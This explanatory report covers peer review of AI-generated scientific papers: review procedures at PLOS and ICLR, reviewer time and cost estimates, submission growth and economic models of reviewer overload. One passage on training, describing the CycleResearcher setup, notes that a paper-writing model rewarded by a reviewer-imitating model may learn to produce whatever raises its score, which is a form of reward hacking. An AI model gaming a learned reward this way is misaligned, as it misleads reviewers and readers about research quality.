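# Human peer review of AI-generated scientific papers: reviewer cost, scale limits and the use of review data for model training

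## How peer review works and what counts as an AI-generated paper

In peer review, specialists judge a piece of research before a journal or conference publishes it. It is the main form of quality control in science, and it depends on researchers who take time from their own work to read other people's. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (Kuznetsov, Afzal et al., 2024) traces the procedure to research communities of a few hundred people, few of them trainees. Peer review now serves fields many times that size, and some manuscripts come from AI systems that can take a project from first idea to finished paper with little human help.

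### A paper at a journal

At PLOS Biology, a selective journal published by PLOS, an author first uploads a PDF of the manuscript and a cover letter, according to the journal's *Editorial and Peer Review Process*. A staff editor, employed by the journal, reads the paper and decides whether to take it further. An editor who is unsure can consult an academic editor, a working scientist who advises the journal alongside a research job. Most authors hear back within five days. A rejection at this stage, before any outside reviewer has read the paper, is called a desk rejection. If the paper goes forward, the author supplies the full submission, and journal staff check the paperwork on competing interests, funding, ethical standards and data availability.

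The staff editor then looks for reviewers based on their expertise, reputation, past reviewing and other people's suggestions. Authors can rule out up to three people without giving a reason. Reviewers typically have 14 days to write their reports. The editor shares the reports with the panel without names, gives everyone two working days to comment, and makes the decision with the academic editor. They may reject the paper, accept it, or request changes, which can include new experiments. If they request changes, the authors send back a revised paper with a written response to the reviewers.

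Staff have less to decide at PLOS ONE, which takes papers from all the sciences. According to PLOS ONE's *The Academic Editor Role*, an active researcher takes on one or two new manuscripts a month, finds reviewers for each and makes the decision.

### A paper at a machine-learning conference

In machine learning, the most prestigious places to publish are conferences, and a conference reviews all its submissions at once. Two to four program chairs run the process. Under them are senior area chairs, who handle 20 to 50 papers each, and area chairs, who handle 10 to 20, according to Kuznetsov and colleagues. Area chairs oversee the reviews of their papers and recommend decisions. The reviewers under them typically take three to six papers each, and many have also submitted papers to the same conference.

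The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest of these meetings. It set a paper deadline of September 25, 2026 for its 2027 edition. Submissions first go through formal checks. Under ICLR's author guidelines, a paper can be desk-rejected if its main text is longer than nine pages or if it gives any hint of who the authors are. Software then matches each submission to reviewers, usually three to five at conferences of this kind, based partly on which papers they have bid to read, and avoids conflicts of interest. Each reviewer independently writes a short essay and gives a set of numerical scores.

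The authors saw their reviews on November 5 and had until November 18 to reply and upload a revised version. After that, the reviewers and the area chair confer in private. Reviewers can change their scores, and the area chair writes a short meta-review that summarizes the reviews and adds the chair's own judgement. Senior area chairs help with borderline cases, and the program chairs make the final decisions, due on December 16. Unlike a journal, the conference has no "revise and resubmit" option. A rejected paper often goes to the next conference, where new reviewers assess it from scratch.

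In its retrospective on the previous round, ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, a little over four reviews per person. The conference accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of all submissions, or 39% of those neither withdrawn nor desk-rejected.

### Who gets paid, and who sees what

PLOS employs its staff editors, but its reviewers are volunteers, and PLOS ONE's *Guidelines for Reviewers* set them a target of ten days. ICLR's reviewers are volunteers too, although authors who submit several papers have to review in return. ICLR rewards its best reviewers with a permanent acknowledgement on the conference website, according to its 2026 reviewer guide. Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* describes a journal that charges authors £1,950 on acceptance and pays reviewers $100 per review, but it had published only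 50 papers when the article was written.

Most venues hide the reviewers' names from the authors. If the reviewers can see the authors' names, as they can by default at PLOS Biology, the review is single-blind. ICLR uses double-blind review, which also hides the authors' names from the reviewers, to keep an author's fame or employer from swaying the score. Reviewers sometimes learn who wrote a paper anyway, because ICLR lets authors post their papers online under their own names during review.

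"Open review" makes the review process public. ICLR posts its reviews on a website called OpenReview, where anyone with an account can comment under their own name. After the decisions, ICLR adds the authors' names to every submission, including rejected and withdrawn ones, but the reviewers stay anonymous. Each round produces a large public collection of papers with expert reviews and decisions, which is one reason so much research on automated reviewing uses ICLR data.

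The anonymity matters to the people involved. During the 2026 round, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the papers. ICLR soon received reports of threats and attempted collusion. The organisers reset every score to what it was before the authors replied and gave each paper a new area chair.

### Correctness and significance

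A reviewer has to decide whether a paper's claims are correct and whether they matter. The ICLR 2027 chairs treat these as independent questions. They call correctness mostly objective, though it can take a huge amount of work to verify, and importance entirely subjective.

The example reviews that ICLR gives its reviewers show what the work involves. In one, the reviewer cannot see how a squared term disappears between two lines of a proof on page 18, and suspects that the proof relies on an assumption at the bottom of page 17 more than the authors admit. Both passages are well past the nine pages that ICLR now requires reviewers to read. In the other, the reviewer asks why the authors ran so few trials and how they tuned their settings, and objects that they used the same step size for every method, which may have favored their own. Raising such questions takes someone who knows where papers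 in the area tend to go wrong. Settling them may mean reworking the proof or rerunning the experiments, and hardly any reviewer has time to rerun experiments. Reviewers may look at the authors' code but do not have to. In practice, "correct" often means that an expert read the paper carefully and found nothing wrong.

A reviewer can't settle whether a finding is important by doing more work. Its importance depends on what other researchers do with it, which may take years to become clear. Until then, a reviewer can only offer taste informed by knowledge of the field, and two good reviewers can disagree without either being wrong.

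Venues differ in how much weight they give to a paper's novelty, importance and interest to readers. PLOS ONE asks its editors to judge technical rigour and to leave novelty and impact to readers. Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) puts evidence first. Its *Acceptance Criteria* then require only that some of its readers would be interested in the paper and could follow it, and a reviewer who is unsure about the interest should assume it exists. eLife, a life-sciences journal, no longer makes an accept-or-reject decision after review. Its editors rate significance from "useful" to "landmark" and evidence from "inadequate" to "exceptional", and one of its hypothetical examples is a fundamental discovery with inadequate functional analyses. Most conferences still reduce these judgments to an overall score and a yes-or-no decision, so a low score may mean that the reviewer found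 a broken proof or only that the paper didn't interest them.

### Three degrees of AI involvement

In this report, a paper counts as AI-generated only if an AI system did most of the research and most of the writing. For example, an AI research agent might choose the question, run the experiments and write the paper with little human help. People also use the term for AI-written text, where a language model produced the prose regardless of who did the research, and for AI-edited prose, where a person did the research and wrote the paper and a model corrected the grammar.

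A paper's text and the research behind it can involve AI to different degrees. One scientist may do a year of laboratory work and let a model write the paper. Another may let an agent do the research, then write the paper without AI. Software that looks for AI-written text would flag the first paper and pass the second, because it measures only writing style.

Conferences also differ in which uses of AI they restrict or require authors to disclose. For position papers, which argue for a view, NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, allows AI in the research but wants the text to be substantially human-written, with AI used only for tasks such as copy-editing. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* is stricter about research than writing. It requires authors to disclose AI help with hypotheses, experimental design, proofs or the interpretation of results, but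 only recommends disclosure for drafting and editing text. The boundary between the two categories is blurry, since "implement methods" is in the first and "create or edit software code" is in the second. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) offers publishers finer categories.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, describes The AI Scientist, the best-documented research agent. It wrote a paper that scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. The program calls ordinary language models in a fixed order. It first prompts a model for research ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan, and searches a database of papers to discard ideas too close to existing work. A model then writes the code for an experiment, and the program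 runs it. If the code crashes, the program sends the error message to a model for repair. If it runs, a second model inspects the charts. The program develops many variants in parallel and builds on the most promising, moving from a rough prototype through tuning to the main experiments, and then to tests that remove one component at a time to see what it contributed. A model keeps lab notes throughout, then uses the notes and charts to fill in a blank conference template section by section, with up to 20 rounds of literature search for the citations. Finally, an automated reviewer writes five reviews and a meta-review. The models in this version date from 2024 and 2025, and the faults the developers list, such as naive ideas, faulty implementations and inaccurate citations, are those of that generation.

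### How a model learns from reviews

Reviews can also be used to train AI systems, both those that review papers and those that write them. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes these numbers step by step to move the model's output towards a target, which depends on the training method.

In fine-tuning, developers take a model already trained on general text and train it further on papers paired with expert reviews. Each step makes the experts' words a little more probable. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenReviewer, a model fine-tuned on 79,000 expert reviews. Because the model learns to imitate reviewers, it picks up their bad habits along with the good ones.

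People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one. One reviewer may give a 6 to a paper that another would give an 8, but a single reader who compares two papers applies the same standard to both. Preference learning therefore uses pairs of items, with the better one in each pair marked.

A reward model turns such judgements into a score. It takes in one item, say a paper, and gives out a number r. In the usual set-up the probability that a person prefers A to B is

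P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

and training adjusts the scores until the real winners come out as probable winners. Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of one point means 73% and a lead of two means 88%. Only the gap between two scores has a meaning here. Developers can also skip the pairs and train a model directly on the scores that reviewers gave.

Reinforcement learning trains a system using scores instead of example answers. The system makes an attempt and receives a score, and over many rounds training shifts it towards the kinds of attempt that scored well. Wu and colleagues describe a system called CycleResearcher in which one model, trained to mimic reviewers' scores, supplies the reward for a second model that writes papers. The second model learns to produce whatever raises its score, which may be better research or anything the first model wrongly scores as better research.

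### Cheap papers and scarce reviewers

All of these methods start from human judgements, and few people can provide good ones. Machine learning had more newcomers than experts to review them even before AI tools could do much of the research. The ICLR 2027 chairs write that AI systems can now produce "paper-shaped objects" for users who do not know the related work and could not verify the paper's main claims themselves. Reviewing has not become any quicker, and if anything it is harder, because fluent text in the right format used to be some evidence that the author knew the field. The chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 position-paper track call AI-generated text "often slick" and warn that it can stray far from what the authors meant.

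A language model can invent a reference in a second, but catching invented references takes much more work. In the 2026 round, ICLR ran a program that looked up every citation in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance over foreign titles that authors had translated into English, so area chairs checked the flagged references by hand and program chairs checked them again. At least three people had to look at each flagged paper to establish whether the works it cited existed.

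## What a human review costs

Checking that a paper's references exist is a small part of reviewing it. The full cost per paper is the number of reviews, times the hours each takes, times the value of an hour of an expert's time, plus the value of the time the editor or area chair spends on the paper. Conferences publish the number of reviews, but the hours come from surveys and guesses, and most estimates leave out the area chairs' time.

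### Hours per review

*A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021), a widely cited paper, estimates that reviewing for journals took about 131 million hours in 2020. Journals published 4.7 million articles that year. The paper assumes that they accept 55% of the papers they send to reviewers, which means another 3.8 million were reviewed and rejected. It also assumes three reviews for each accepted paper and two for each rejected one, or 21.8 million reviews in total, at six hours each. It converts the hours to almost 15,000 years of 24-hour days, which is about 65,000 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year.

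The six-hour estimate comes from surveys that asked reviewers to recall how long they had spent. A 2008 survey found an average of 8.5 hours. In 2009, 3,597 reviewers reported an average of six hours on their latest review, and a 2016 survey found a median of five. Aczel and colleagues chose six partly because people tend to overestimate how much they work. They found no objective measure of reviewing time. The closest was the average length of reviews in one large database, about 390 words, which can't be converted into hours.

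Estimates for machine-learning conferences assume less time per review than the six hours in the journal surveys. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) allows two hours for a review done properly. At that rate, with three reviews for each of 30,709 submissions, reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 took 184,000 hours, three-quarters of them spent on papers it rejected. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026), by the same three researchers in the same month, allows three hours. ICLR 2027 had 125,048 reviews of 40,458 papers by early November, which the paper puts at 375,000 hours, or 188 working years. The total would be 125 working years at two hours a review and 375 at six.

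*The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a newer survey of 120 researchers, puts the load at 25 to 32 reviews a year per researcher, about two-thirds of them for conferences. That is roughly three weeks of full-time work a year at four hours a review, or four to five weeks at six hours. The load is uneven. Of the 14 people who reported more than 36 conference reviews in the past year, 12 had tenured positions. For comparison, Aczel and colleagues give an average of 4.73 reviews a year for journal reviewers in all fields. People who answer a survey about reviewing load may well review more than most.

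### The load at ICLR 2026

The 76,139 reviews for ICLR 2026 average 4.2 per reviewer. ICLR's retrospective describes 13,763 accept-or-reject decisions as based on those reviews. The average per paper is lower than the 5.5 this implies, because authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, many of which already had reviews.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economics paper on AI and work, counts 75,859 reviews across 19,474 reviewed submissions in the public records. The correct average is therefore about 3.9 reviews per paper. Far more papers were reviewed than received decisions, so the total must include reviews of papers withdrawn after review. If those papers received the average number, they account for nearly 20,000 of the reviews.

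If each review takes four hours, the average ICLR reviewer spent 17 hours and all reviewers together spent about 305,000 hours. This total leaves out the area chairs, who had extra work in 2026. ICLR asked them to recheck reviews that two AI detectors had both flagged as entirely machine-written. After reviewers' names leaked, the newly assigned chairs also had to work out how the interrupted discussions would have ended. ICLR did not publish the area chairs' hours. If a chair spends two hours on each paper, which is only a guess, that adds about an eighth to the reviewers' time.

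### The price of an hour

Aczel and colleagues valued reviewers' time by salary, averaging the pay of a postdoctoral researcher and a full professor and dividing by annual working hours. An hour was worth $69.25 in the United States, $57.21 in the United Kingdom and $33.26 in China. At that rate, a six-hour review by a US researcher costs about $415 in salary, and all reviews by US researchers in 2020 cost more than $1.5 billion. These figures exclude pensions, offices and other overheads, so $100 an hour is a reasonable round figure for a US reviewer today.

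Another way to estimate the cost of a review is to look at the fees at journals that pay reviewers. Aczel and colleagues mention medical journals that pay for statistical reviews and finance journals that pay for quick reports. The Company of Biologists, a not-for-profit publisher, is testing payments of £220 per manuscript at its journal Biology Open, which works out to £55 an hour for a four-hour review and about £37 for a six-hour one. The $100 per review that another journal pays, mentioned earlier, is closer to a token payment than a wage, at less than $17 an hour for a six-hour review.

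### The cost of producing a paper

Published figures for the cost of an AI-generated paper run from about two dollars to several thousand. They measure different things.

Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* gives the figures of $140 and 15 hours for The AI Scientist, the research agent described in the previous section. The $140 is a rough estimate by Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers. The paper passed review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, according to an outside researcher quoted in the article. The team submitted three papers and one was accepted, so the cost per acceptance was about $420 if all three cost the same.

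*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites the two-dollar figure as one estimate of the cost of a fully machine-made conference submission. It takes the figure from *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which took it from work by Schmidgall and colleagues. In that work, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed the task in about 19 minutes for $2.33, with a success rate of 94.3%. Shan and colleagues add less than a dollar for a second agent that submits the paper. They are worried that someone could flood a conference with junk to raise the acceptance odds of a few chosen papers, and for that purpose a paper only has to look plausible. Two dollars is a fair estimate for that kind of paper, but it is poor evidence about the cost of a paper worth reading.

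Better AI-generated research costs more to produce. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran groups of AI agents on several scientific fields for about four weeks. They paid $800 a month in subscriptions, but the usage would have cost more than $15,000 at the providers' metered prices. The agents produced material for 45 potential papers, about half of them complete drafts, and eight proposed experimental programs, or roughly $280 per item at metered prices. ScientistTwo, a Google system that tries to improve on published machine-learning methods, averaged about $3,800 per problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that the cost of a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about five to ten each year on the benchmarks measured so far, although the most capable models have become more expensive.

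They also estimated what it would take to check their own agents' output. At three working days per item, which they think is short for a careful check, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to check all 53 items. At eight hours a day and $100 an hour, each check would cost $2,400, over eight times what the item cost to produce.

### One thousand papers

If people reviewed 1,000 AI-generated papers as a conference would, with four reviews per paper and four hours per review, the work would take 16,000 hours. That is about nine years of full-time work for one person, at the US average of 1,767 hours a year. At $100 an hour, the reviews would cost $1.6 million, or $1,600 a paper. Producing the same papers would cost $140,000 at Clune's figure.

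The machine took about as long per paper (15 hours) as the reviewers do (16 hours), but its time costs only about $9 an hour, and anyone with the money can run a thousand copies at once.

The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Case | Reviews per paper | Hours per review | Price of an hour | Total hours | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews at US salaries | 3 | 2 | $69.25 | 6,000 | $416 |
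| ICLR 2027 numbers, three-hour reviews | 3.1 | 3 | $100 | 9,300 | $930 |
| Main example | 4 | 4 | $100 | 16,000 | $1,600 |
| Main example at Chinese salaries | 4 | 4 | $33.26 | 16,000 | $532 |
| Six-hour reviews, as in the 2009 survey | 4 | 6 | $100 | 24,000 | $2,400 |
| 8.5-hour reviews, as in the 2008 survey | 4 | 8.5 | $100 | 34,000 | $3,400 |

Two hours of an area chair's time per paper would add $200 to the main example. Aczel and colleagues estimate that journals reject 45% of submissions before review. At that rate, the average cost falls to $880 per submitted paper, plus the editors' time.

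In every row, reviewing costs more than the $140 it took to make The AI Scientist's paper, but less than the $3,800 that ScientistTwo cost per problem. So checking costs more than producing for cheap papers but not for expensive ones, and cheap papers are the ones people can afford to submit by the thousand.

Adding more reviews per paper takes a lot of reviewer time for a small improvement in decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR 2027 with 3.9 reviews per paper, the same as in 2026. The extra 33,000 reviews would take about 50 working years. In the simulation, they raised the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% from 58.5% to 60.8%. The simulation ranked papers by what independent reviewers would agree on.

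### Who pays

A conference that relies on volunteers pays nothing for its reviews, and neither does the person who submits the papers. Reviewers' employers pay for the hours spent during the working day, and reviewers do the rest in their own time. FORRT's *Diamond Reviewer Pledge*, a campaign that asks researchers to review for journals that charge neither authors nor readers, points out that most reviewers are on public salaries while publishers charge for the result. In the example, someone who spends $140,000 on machine-made papers uses up $1.6 million of other people's time. At $2.33 a paper, they would spend only $2,330 to use up the same amount.

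Publishers don't pay for reviewing, so they have little reason to economise on it. Aczel and colleagues observe that pressure on publishers to lower their prices may therefore not reduce the cost of review.

If reviewers are paid, the journal or conference has to fund their work. At Biology Open's rate, ICLR's 2026 reviews would have cost about £16.8 million, or nearly £860 per submission. Payment also gives an editor grounds to insist on a deadline, as Biology Open does. Daniel Gorelick, the journal's editor-in-chief, has written a preprint about the scheme, which Wilson (2026), in *ECR Asks*, lists as a pilot study. Because the scheme combines payment with a deadline, faster reviews alone would not show which of the two was responsible.

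Paying reviewers does not make a paper quicker to read or, at least in the short run, train new experts, so a journal that pays may simply draw reviewers away from one that doesn't. A flat fee per manuscript also rewards speed, because a reviewer who spends one hour instead of four earns four times as much per hour. Someone still has to judge whether the review is good. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with human reviews written by well-paid experts, but editors and authors had also judged those human reviews to be unusually good.

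### Costs outside the calculation

The $1,600 covers one round at one venue, but most rejected papers are submitted again elsewhere. If each venue accepts one paper in four and authors try up to three venues, a paper goes through 2.3 rounds of review on average, and the cost rises to about $3,700. An AI agent can reformat and resubmit a rejected paper for almost nothing, as Shan and colleagues point out, so AI-generated papers could go through more rounds than that. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, finds that resubmission also limits the effect of submission fees at economics journals, because a fee reduces the total demand for referees only if authors give up, try fewer journals or move to ones that ask for fewer reports.

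A reviewer can also spend four hours on a paper and catch very little. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had planted in a manuscript. At ICLR, the average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, according to *Execution and Evaluation*. Length is a crude measure of quality, since a short review may be a good one. But if reviewers respond to a heavier load by reading less carefully, the calculation will show a saving from the shorter hours and leave out the burden on readers who later build on a faulty paper.

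AI-generated papers may create more work for reviewers. Peer review assumes that authors have already checked their work, and Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that this first check is missing when one person can produce more than they can read. If the submitter hasn't spent the three days on the paper, the reviewers are the first people to look at it, and they have four hours each.

Finally, a salary measures what an employer pays for an hour of work, which may be much less than the hour was worth. The people best able to review a paper on a narrow topic are often also the best able to do the next piece of research on it, and they could have spent those nine years of reviewing time on research.

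## When submissions outgrow the supply of reviewers

A conference that pays nothing for its reviews can still run out of them. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, gives the condition for avoiding this: the cost of checking one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, has to stay within what the research community can supply. For a single venue, the supply is its reviewer capacity, meaning the number of competent reviews its people can write in the time available. The load on each person is

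load = papers sent to review × reviews per paper ÷ number of reviewers

At ICLR 2026, the average load was 4.2 reviews per reviewer. If submissions double and the number of reviewers grows by a fifth, the load becomes 4.2 × 2 ÷ 1.2, or 7. At four hours a review, that means 28 hours per reviewer instead of 17. To keep the load at 4.2, chairs would have to desk-reject 40% of the papers or cut the number of reviews per paper from 3.9 to 2.3. ICLR's reviews per paper have since fallen, though by less than that. It had about twice as many papers to review for 2027, and by early November they averaged 3.1 reviews each.

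### How fast submissions are growing

Elsevier's journals received about 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, according to company reports compiled by the economist Achim in *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026). Erik Engstrom, chief executive of Elsevier's parent company, RELX, told investors that growth stayed above 20% in the first half of 2026 (*Half Year Results 2026*, 2026). Achim also gives figures for Springer Nature, another large publisher, and for arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without peer review.

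| Where | Period compared | Latest count | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier journals | 2024 to 2025 | over 4.2 million | about 20% |
| Springer Nature | 2024 to 2025 | 3.1 million | over 30% |
| arXiv | 2024 to 2025 | 284,486 | 14.3% |
| Journals on ScholarOne | first quarter, 2025 to 2026 | no total published | 33% |
| NeurIPS, main track | 2020 to 2025 | 21,575 | 128%, or 18% a year |
| AAAI conference | 2025 to 2026 editions | nearly 29,000 | about 100% |

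The NeurIPS count comes from the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. Arbuzov and colleagues give a figure of 30,709 submissions for 2026, which would be a further rise of 42% if both counts cover the same track.

The number of submissions to AAAI, a general AI conference, depends on when they are counted. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026), written by the program chairs, reports more than 30,000 abstracts and nearly 26,000 papers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) gives the figure of nearly 29,000 in the table, and adds that 22,977 papers remained after the organisers removed those that broke the submission rules. Only those 22,977 papers belong in a calculation of reviewer load.

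Many journals use ScholarOne software to handle submissions, so its figures cover multiple publishers. Josh Dahl, who runs it, reports that first-quarter growth in submissions nearly doubled, from 17% in 2025 to 33% in 2026. Submissions rose 81% at the smallest journals, which receive fewer than 15 a quarter, and 20% at those that receive more than 1,500. The small journals are also the least able to screen the extra papers, because they often have part-time editors and little administrative help.

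### How much of the growth comes from AI

Some of this growth predates generative AI. Achim cites an estimate that the number of scientific publications rose by 4 to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century. Engstrom says Elsevier's submissions used to grow by a high single-digit percentage. If that means 8%, about 12 of the recent 20 percentage points are new, and AI probably accounts for only part of that increase. Engstrom also points to more researchers, more research spending, and authors who may prefer established journals because they worry about research integrity. The rapid growth at NeurIPS since 2020 includes more than two years before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

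*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) gives the most direct estimate of AI's effect on manuscript output. According to Achim's summary, researchers who took up language models produced 24 to 89% more manuscripts afterwards, depending on the field and the researcher. If one author in five takes up the tools in a given year, which is only an assumption, total output rises by 5 to 18% from this alone, and adding an older trend of 8% brings the rise to 13 to 27%. Elsevier's growth falls inside that range and Springer Nature's just outside it. However, researchers may take up a writing tool because they already have more to write, in which case the estimate includes papers they would have written anyway.

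The estimate also concerns researchers who use language models, so most of the extra manuscripts are probably human research with AI-written text. It provides little evidence about research agents. Nobody has a good count of AI-generated papers among the millions of submissions, and Dahl acknowledges that the ScholarOne data cannot separate low-effort AI papers from real growth in research.

Submission counts also rise when authors resubmit rejected manuscripts to other journals. Elsevier received over 20% more submissions in the first half of 2026 but published only 7% more articles, so its acceptance rate fell by about a tenth in a year. Springer Nature's *Strong H1 performance led by momentum in Research* (2026) puts growth in published articles across the whole market at about 8%. A paper normally appears on arXiv only once, so arXiv's 14.3% growth is a better guide to the growth in new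 manuscripts, at least in the fields arXiv covers.

### Finding people to review

Researchers accepted 43% of the review invitations that journals sent through ScholarOne in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), which summarizes a study by Silverchair, the company that owns ScholarOne. At those rates, an editor who wanted three reviewers had to send about 7 invitations in 2018 (3 ÷ 0.43) and about 14 in 2024 (3 ÷ 0.22). American Nurse's *The Writing Mind* reports the same change as 2.3 invitations per reviewer in 2018 and 4.5 now.

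These are averages, and an editor who still sends seven invitations does worse than they suggest. If each person decides independently, the chance of getting at least three reviewers has fallen from 64% at the old rate to 18% at the new one.

Editors also spend time waiting for people who decline or never answer. Silverchair reports a combined 407 days of such waiting for every 100 invitations. That comes to about 18 days for each reviewer found, if the editor sends invitations one at a time. Sending several at once is faster, but it uses up more people's goodwill and sometimes produces more reviewers than the paper needs.

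A falling acceptance rate does not by itself mean that people review less. As Achim points out, capacity also depends on how many people editors can ask, and ScholarOne's pool of reviewers has grown by 54% since 2018. Invitations have more than doubled. If they had exactly doubled, editors would now get 44 reviewers from every 200 invitations, compared with 43 from every 100 in 2018. That would be almost the same number of reviews from a pool 54% larger, or about a third fewer reviews per person. The true drop is probably somewhat smaller, because invitations rose by more than that.

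Silverchair's *Future of Peer Review Report 2025* (2025) shows that reviewer output rose by 60 to 93% between 2018 and 2024 in East, South and Southeast Asia and in North Africa, and fell slightly in Western Europe and the Americas. Researchers in East and Southeast Asia are also more likely to accept an invitation, so the shortage will seem worse than it is to an editor who keeps inviting the same people in the United States and Western Europe. Silverchair found that editors' most common methods of finding reviewers are the least effective, and that people accept most often when they already have a relationship with whoever is asking.

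The share of review invitations that led to a completed review was falling before language models could have affected it. Achim cites figures from six ecology and evolution journals, where the share fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

### Do more authors bring more reviewers?

One counterargument is that the reviewer pool ought to grow with submissions, because authors can also review. AAAI-26 is the best evidence for this. Verma reports that submissions about doubled and the review committee tripled to 28,000 people. The committee grew because AAAI told all authors to expect to join the reviewer pool, subject to a check on their research experience. In the first phase, the organisers assigned each of 22,495 papers three ordinary reviewers from a pool of 24,854, or roughly three papers per reviewer.

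Authors can supply enough reviews for a conference because ordinary papers have several authors. AAAI-26 had about 70,000 distinct authors on nearly 26,000 papers, or 2.7 per paper. At three reviews per paper, each author would need to write an average of about 1.1 reviews.

A sole author who submits ten AI-generated papers creates demand for 30 reviews and adds at most one reviewer. The effect is milder when everyone in a field produces 24 to 89% more papers, but each reviewer's load still rises by the same percentage because the number of people has not changed. The reviewer pool therefore keeps up when submissions grow because new researchers join, but falls behind when each researcher writes more, as happens with AI.

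Even when the reviewer pool keeps up in numbers, its members may know less. The AAAI committee was about 40% of the size of the author list, so most authors did not serve. In 2025, NeurIPS had to recruit more of its area chairs from self-nominated candidates, and more of its area chairs were new to the role. The conference's chairs write that even experienced reviewers may struggle with new topics whose expert communities are still forming. A conference may therefore have enough reviewers but no one who can check a particular proof.

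### How overload attracts more submissions

In *Screening, Sorting, and the Feedback Cycles That Imperil Peer Review*, Carl Bergstrom and Kevin Gross (2026) model a loop that Achim describes briefly. Extra submissions strain reviewers, who then judge less accurately, and this encourages further submissions.

A made-up example shows how less careful reviewing can lead to more submissions. If an acceptance is worth 100 hours of work to an author, and careful reviewers would accept the author's weak paper 5% of the time, the expected gain from submitting is 5 hours. Preparing the submission takes 10 hours, so the author doesn't submit. If tired reviewers would accept the paper 15% of the time, the expected gain rises to 15 hours and the author submits. Tired reviewers also wrongly reject more strong papers, which are then resubmitted and need another round of review.

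Whether such a loop settles down depends on how strongly authors respond. If every ten extra submissions cause enough errors to attract five more, a surge of 1,000 papers levels off at 2,000. If every ten attract another ten, the surge keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it, such as a cap on submissions or a wave of desk rejections.

Faster writing can start this loop before reviewers make any more mistakes than usual. If an AI system cuts the author's 10 hours to one, the weak paper is worth submitting even with a 5% chance of acceptance. More accurate review would help slow the loop, and Achim mentions work by Liu and Tan on that possibility, but it would not deter an author who can produce papers with almost no effort.

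### Achim's model of reviewer withdrawal

Achim describes a separate mechanism that works even if the number of researchers stays fixed. The model has researchers, one editor and volunteer reviewers. Each researcher knows how good their own project is. The editor can see the project's scope, meaning how ambitious it is, but not its quality. The editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope. The reviewers decide how many hours to offer before they know which papers they will get.

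Everyone in the model cares about verified value, the contribution to knowledge that a paper is expected to make once reviewers have tested it. Deeper review establishes more verified value, and an hour of review establishes more on a strong paper than on a weak one. The editor therefore wants to spend review time on the strong papers, and has to work out which those are.

Costly work used to help. Under the editor's rule, ambitious papers get a more valuable review, and a weak researcher could get one too by submitting something just as ambitious. The weak researcher holds back as long as

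gain from the better review ≤ extra cost of the more ambitious paper

Suppose a weak researcher would gain 10 by imitating an ambitious paper, at an extra cost of 15. Imitation isn't worthwhile, so the editor can use a paper's scope to distinguish strong researchers from weak ones. If AI cuts the extra cost to 3, imitation becomes worthwhile. To prevent it, the editor can demand much more scope from strong researchers, but reviewers then have to read all of it. Or the editor can reduce the advantage that ambitious papers get until it is worth no more than 3, which means reviewing strong and weak papers more alike. Achim proves that as production costs approach zero, maintaining any fixed advantage eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows.

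Even the editor's best rule misallocates reviewers' effort. It gives strong papers less scrutiny than they merit, because a more generous review would tempt imitators, and it gives weak papers more than they merit to discourage that imitation. Beyond some level of technology, reviewers establish no more knowledge in the same number of hours as papers become easier to produce, and they may establish less.

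The reviewers then respond. They offer hours up to the point where

cost of one more hour = φ × (verified value ÷ total hours)

where φ is the weight they give to contributing to science. AI has made papers cheaper and has left the cost of a reviewer's hour alone, so the left side has not moved. When the average hour achieves less, the right side falls and people offer fewer hours, which reduces the verified knowledge again. In one version of the model, where 1% more reviewer time yields half a percent more knowledge, withdrawal turns a loss of 3% into a loss of 4%.

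The result reverses if the editor can see quality directly, so the damage in this model comes from the editor's inability to see it. When quality is visible, imitation no longer works, and cheaper production leaves both reviewer hours and verified knowledge the same or higher. Better information before review, or tools that make papers faster to check, also raise both or leave them unchanged.

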